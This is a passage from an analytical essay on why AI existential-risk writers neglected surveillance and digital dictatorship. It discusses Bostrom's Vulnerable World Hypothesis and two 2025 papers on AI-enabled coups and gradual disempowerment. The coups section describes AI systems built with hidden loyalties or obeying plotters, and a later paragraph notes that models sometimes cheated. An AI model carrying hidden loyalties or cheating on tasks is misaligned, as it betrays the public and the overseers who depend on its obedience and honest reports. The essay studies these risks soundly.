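A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this belief. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that whoever first controls a superintelligence would use it to set up a tyranny. If engineers have a 20 percent chance of learning to control such a machine, the chance of tyranny is 6 percent and the chance of losing control is 80 percent. If they have a 90 percent chance, the chance of tyranny rises to 27 percent and the chance of losing control falls to 10 percent. A writer therefore has good reason to focus on loss of control if they expect engineers to fail, and on tyranny if they expect them to succeed.

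This explanation fits how Russell divides his book. The chapter on misuse takes up 29 of the 256 pages before the appendices, while the six chapters on overly intelligent machines and how to keep them beneficial take up about 125. The explanation also fits Bostrom, who was among the most worried about control.

This explanation fits Tegmark less well, because his security bracelets carry out a massacre that human police might refuse to commit. Dafoe, too, wrote that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of military officers, whose consent was "one check on leaders" in the past. Both men saw the danger in obedient machines without Harari's help, which may be why they didn't cite him for it.

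The calculation also leaves out weaker AI. A dictator doesn't need superintelligence to run face recognition at a railway station, and engineers can already make such a system do what he wants. Anyone who expects politics to change a great deal before superintelligence arrives can't treat alignment as a problem that comes first.

### Near-term and long-term AI

Many researchers at the time divided the subject by date. Those who worked on "near-term" AI studied privacy, bias and accountability, while those who worked on "long-term" AI studied machines more capable than humans. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led two research centres in Cambridge, argued that this split was a mistake, because decisions about today's systems shape later ones and each group could learn from the other.

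Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They argued that the two labels mix up four separate questions: how capable the AI has to be, when its effects occur, how certain they are, and how extreme. Applying their questions to the two dangers shows why Harari's argument had no natural home:

| Question | Unaligned superintelligence | Harari's digital dictatorship |
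|---|---|---|
| How capable must the AI be? | Far beyond the systems of 2019 | Not far beyond them |
| When would the effects come? | Later, then forever | Within decades, perhaps lasting much longer |
| How certain are they? | Speculative | Partly visible already |
| How extreme are they? | Could end humanity | Could end freedom in many countries |

The capabilities behind digital dictatorship are near-term, but their possible consequences are long-term. The essay might have seemed too speculative to researchers on bias, and its technology too ordinary to researchers on superintelligence.

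Harari, who wrote about digital dictatorship himself, noticed the split. In his review of *Life 3.0*, which Gulf News reprinted, he remarked that Tegmark soon leaves "familiar debates" about jobs and privacy for questions closer to philosophy and theology.

Some readers concerned with long-term AI risk thought the familiar debates about AI were a distraction. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020) says Russell's chapter on misuse was "probably supposed to be an irrelevant middle chapter". The reviewer doubts that faked videos, biased algorithms or job losses had done as much harm as the newspapers claimed. But he sees why Russell included them, since readers who already believe that AI is causing trouble will find it easier to believe that a cleverer AI could cause more. If he is right, Russell discussed surveillance partly to prepare readers for his argument about the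 risks of more capable AI.

Effective altruists had a further reason to leave surveillance to others. They advise people to work on problems that are large, solvable and neglected, because an extra person usually adds less to a problem that many others already study. Dafoe called the possibility of radically transformative AI "strikingly neglected", but thousands of lawyers, journalists and campaigners already worked on privacy, and surveillance had received wide attention since Snowden's leaks.

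Another reason, according to Dafoe, is that questions about inequality, surveillance and forms of government are generally less relevant if human-level AI arrives within ten years. Political systems often take longer than that to change, so a researcher who expected human-level AI soon would prioritize other questions.

Yet Dafoe also shows that the split wasn't absolute. His slides for a machine-learning conference list mass surveillance and repression among the "extreme challenges from near-term AI". 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* summarises his view, which is quite close to Harari's, that the AI of 2018 could lead to universal surveillance given more data, sensors and computing power, even if nobody improved the technology.

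The division of labour is probably the best single explanation for why the books treat surveillance so briefly, since it predicts that they would name the problem and move on, as Russell did twice. It justifies that brevity less well, because leaving a subject to specialists makes sense if someone later combines their work, and the question of whether concentrated data would help a dictator reach superintelligence first fell outside both groups' subjects.

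### Surveillance as protection

Harari and Zuboff treat mass surveillance as a danger. A month after *Human Compatible* came out, Bostrom published a paper arguing that mass surveillance might also save civilisation.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are inventions that do good, and grey ones do some harm as well. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which he credits to luck rather than care.

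Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard couldn't have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have had the same idea. No government could have collected all the glass and metal in the world. Sooner or later people would have started destroying cities, whether for money, for revenge or out of curiosity.

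The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
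3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

If making a bomb were that easy, deterrence would fail, because some people don't care about punishment. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this. In a world of 7.7 billion, that would be more than 7,700 people, each able to destroy a city, and the police would have to catch all of them beforehand.

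He illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, and AI interprets the recordings in real time. If the AI detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the video and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people monitor the officers for abuse.

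Money wouldn't be the obstacle to the system. Bostrom estimates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of the world's output. For 7.7 billion people that is about $1.1 trillion, which in 2019 was slightly more than 1 percent of output at market exchange rates and slightly less after adjusting for differences in prices.

He also suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. With 7,700 plotters, that would mean 770,000 innocent prisoners. The arrest quotas in Xinjiang suggest that a state allowed to imprison people on weak evidence might exceed that ratio.

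### Did Bostrom recommend it?

Bostrom warns that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, that people who know they are on the record might become "guarded and blandly conventional", and that a bad world government could end political progress for good. Domestic surveillance also does little about dangers that come from governments themselves, and it might make wars worse. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh, but he does not say whether they do.

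Bostrom does argue that waiting to build a surveillance system could be fatal, because the system takes years to build and a blogger might publish a recipe for mass destruction with only hours of warning. So a government might build it early and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future tyrant would only have to switch on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can see the data. He adds that a careful project in calm times might reduce the danger by forestalling a reckless one in a crisis.

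Readers disagreed about whether Bostrom was advocating mass surveillance. Futurism reported that he "suggests we lean into mass government surveillance". In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp described his paper as arguing for extreme surveillance that an authoritarian state could take over. Defenders replied that he was analysing a hypothetical case and that critics were leaving out the condition his argument depends on.

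Both sides can find support in the text. Bostrom states the condition and his reservations, but the paper appeared in a policy journal and opens with a box headed "Policy Implications", where he writes that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would need real-time worldwide surveillance. He ends by telling readers who can influence policing or global governance to bear in mind that fundamental changes may be the only general protection. Bostrom didn't recommend building the panopticon now, but an official who read only the first and last pages could easily think he had.

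Bostrom says in the paper that he will write almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and global governance, partly because they are "already rather well known and widely appreciated", though he then spends a few paragraphs on them. This is another example of the preference for neglected subjects, and it bears directly on the silence about Harari and Zuboff. That preference is a reasonable way for essayists to divide up work, but it is riskier for someone who wants to weigh surveillance against extinction, because he needs to know how bad the surveillance would be. The history of Xinjiang would have helped Bostrom judge that.

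Dafoe also mentions that extensive surveillance might help prevent world-destroying technology and could help countries verify agreements about AI. So two of the field's leading writers saw a use for something the bestsellers condemned, but this is a weak explanation for why the four books said so little. Three of the books appeared before the paper, and Russell and Ord both describe state surveillance as a threat. Caplan had also warned, in the book Bostrom co-edited, that exaggerated fear of doomsday might become the excuse for a world government that turned totalitarian.

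### Were the bestsellers too careless to cite?

A philosopher or computer scientist might have read Harari and found little to use. He makes large claims quickly and seldom says how a machine would do what he describes. Farrell thought Harari had the effect of AI on dictatorships roughly backwards. Zuboff's book is long, and some of her evidence comes from companies' boasts.

If that was the reason, the existential-risk writers should have turned to more rigorous work on the same subject. Dafoe did so in places. On automation and politics, his notes cite studies of voters in Europe and the United States. But on surveillance, they cite a blog post, a talk at an effective altruism conference, a research report by the same speaker and an article in an online magazine. All four concern ways to search data without exposing it, a useful subject that the bestsellers didn't cover. These choices suggest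 that Dafoe chose sources more by topic and acquaintance than by academic polish.

Russell also drew on popular sources. His index lists the blog Slate Star Codex, and his endnote on surveillance recommends a book by a disillusioned Facebook investor. Tegmark quoted *Homo Deus* on consciousness. Popular writing was acceptable to both when it came from someone they already read or helped with a question they were already asking.

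The existential-risk writers also had no measurements of their own, and Caplan admits that his 5 percent estimate involves "complexity and guesswork". Doubts about rigour may have put some of them off, but none of them says so in the books, and their citation habits are evidence against it.

### Money and ideology

Some critics think the reasons were less innocent. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argued that a "techno-utopian" outlook dominated the study of existential risk. Its adherents value an enormous, technologically advanced future, so they tend to count anything that delays or prevents it as the worst outcome. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to state its moral assumptions, adopt better methods from other risk research, and include more people in its judgements. Cremer later said that colleagues had urged them not to publish, for fear of losing funding.

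Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement, made a harsher case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to eugenics and argue that talk of superintelligence attracts billionaires' money and draws attention away from people AI companies already harm.

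Technology donors funded organisations led by two of these authors. Elon Musk gave $10 million to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute in 2015. Russell's centre at Berkeley started in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. If donors shaped what people wrote, these authors should have been gentle with technology companies, especially Facebook.

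Three years after that grant, Russell blamed social media algorithms for the return of fascism. A suspicious reader could answer that he blamed a badly chosen goal rather than the business, and that a founder of Facebook might find this easier to hear than Zuboff's criticism. But Russell is an engineer who studies badly chosen goals, and he would probably have said the same without the grant. The European Research Council, a public body, funded Bostrom's paper on surveillance.

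James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defended several of the movements in 2023, compared this way of linking them to a conspiracy theory. They had a point, because the label covers both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to stop it. The movements' shared intellectual origin a century ago also does little to explain why Russell left Harari out of his notes.

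The charge about values is better founded, and the writers are fairly open about their priorities. Dafoe writes in his preface that he is addressing people who put extreme stakes first, many of them effective altruists. Someone who counts trillions of possible future lives will spend more pages on extinction than on targeted advertising. But a permanent dictatorship would also be terrible by those values, so they can't justify ignoring how one might arise.

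The acknowledgements offer some plain evidence for Cremer and Kemp's complaint about narrowness. Bostrom thanks Dafoe and Ord for comments on his paper about the urn, Dafoe thanks Bostrom and Ord for help with his research programme, and Russell thanks Tegmark and Ord. People who read each other's drafts tend to pick up each other's references. This can happen without a donor's influence or a shared ideology, and most academic fields work in much the same way. Cremer and Kemp worked at the field's institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, so the field had some room for dissent.

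### Loyal machines return in 2025

In 2025 the field took up two dangers that Harari had described in 2018. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about machines that obey the wrong people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, is about people who lose their bargaining power.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a plotter needs helpers, who may refuse or reveal the plot, and that AI could replace them. They describe three ways this might happen. A leader could order AI systems to be loyal to him personally. Somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government later uses. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or develop weapons.

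They propose that companies train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. The first proposal reverses the usual aim of making AI obey its owner, since an AI that sometimes disobeys becomes a safeguard, like the soldiers in Petrograd.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, buy, fight, vote and pay taxes. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can drift away from what people want, even if each AI does what its owner asks. A state that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to citizens, and citizens with less influence find it harder to change the rules. This argument supplies the steps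 missing from Harari's worry about the useless class. Kulveit and colleagues count the loss of influence as an existential risk because people might never regain it.

Neither paper's argument depends on Harari or Zuboff, and the field had its own source for both ideas. Dafoe's 2018 programme already included both a dictator who doesn't need his officers' consent and a falling share of income for workers. Dafoe thanks Hadshar, who also helped Bostrom with the manuscript about the urn. These connections don't prove where the ideas came from, but they make it likely that the arguments spread mainly among people who knew each other. The further reading list in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* similarly includes Caplan and Dafoe but neither Harari nor Zuboff.

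If this is right, the earlier silence didn't mainly reflect a judgement that the ideas were bad. The field accepted them once its own members had put them in a form it could use, with a mechanism, a claim about permanence and steps an AI company could take. That is evidence against the objection that the ideas themselves lacked rigour, though a lack of rigour in Harari's version may help to explain why these writers didn't start from it. It is also evidence against the cruder charge about funding, since *AI-Enabled Coups* includes the heads of AI companies among the possible plotters.

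The timing fits the explanation about agents and tools. In 2019 an AI that could follow a complicated order was still mostly hypothetical, and researchers worried about whether it would obey. By 2025 people gave language models such orders every day. The models made mistakes and sometimes cheated, but they obeyed often enough for researchers to ask whose orders they would follow. The near-term and long-term camps also had much less reason to stay apart, because the systems in use and the systems people feared were becoming the same.

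The field has not adopted Harari's claim about data. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, the plotters gain their advantage from loyal machines and exclusive access to them. A company chief who had both would not need anyone's biometric data.
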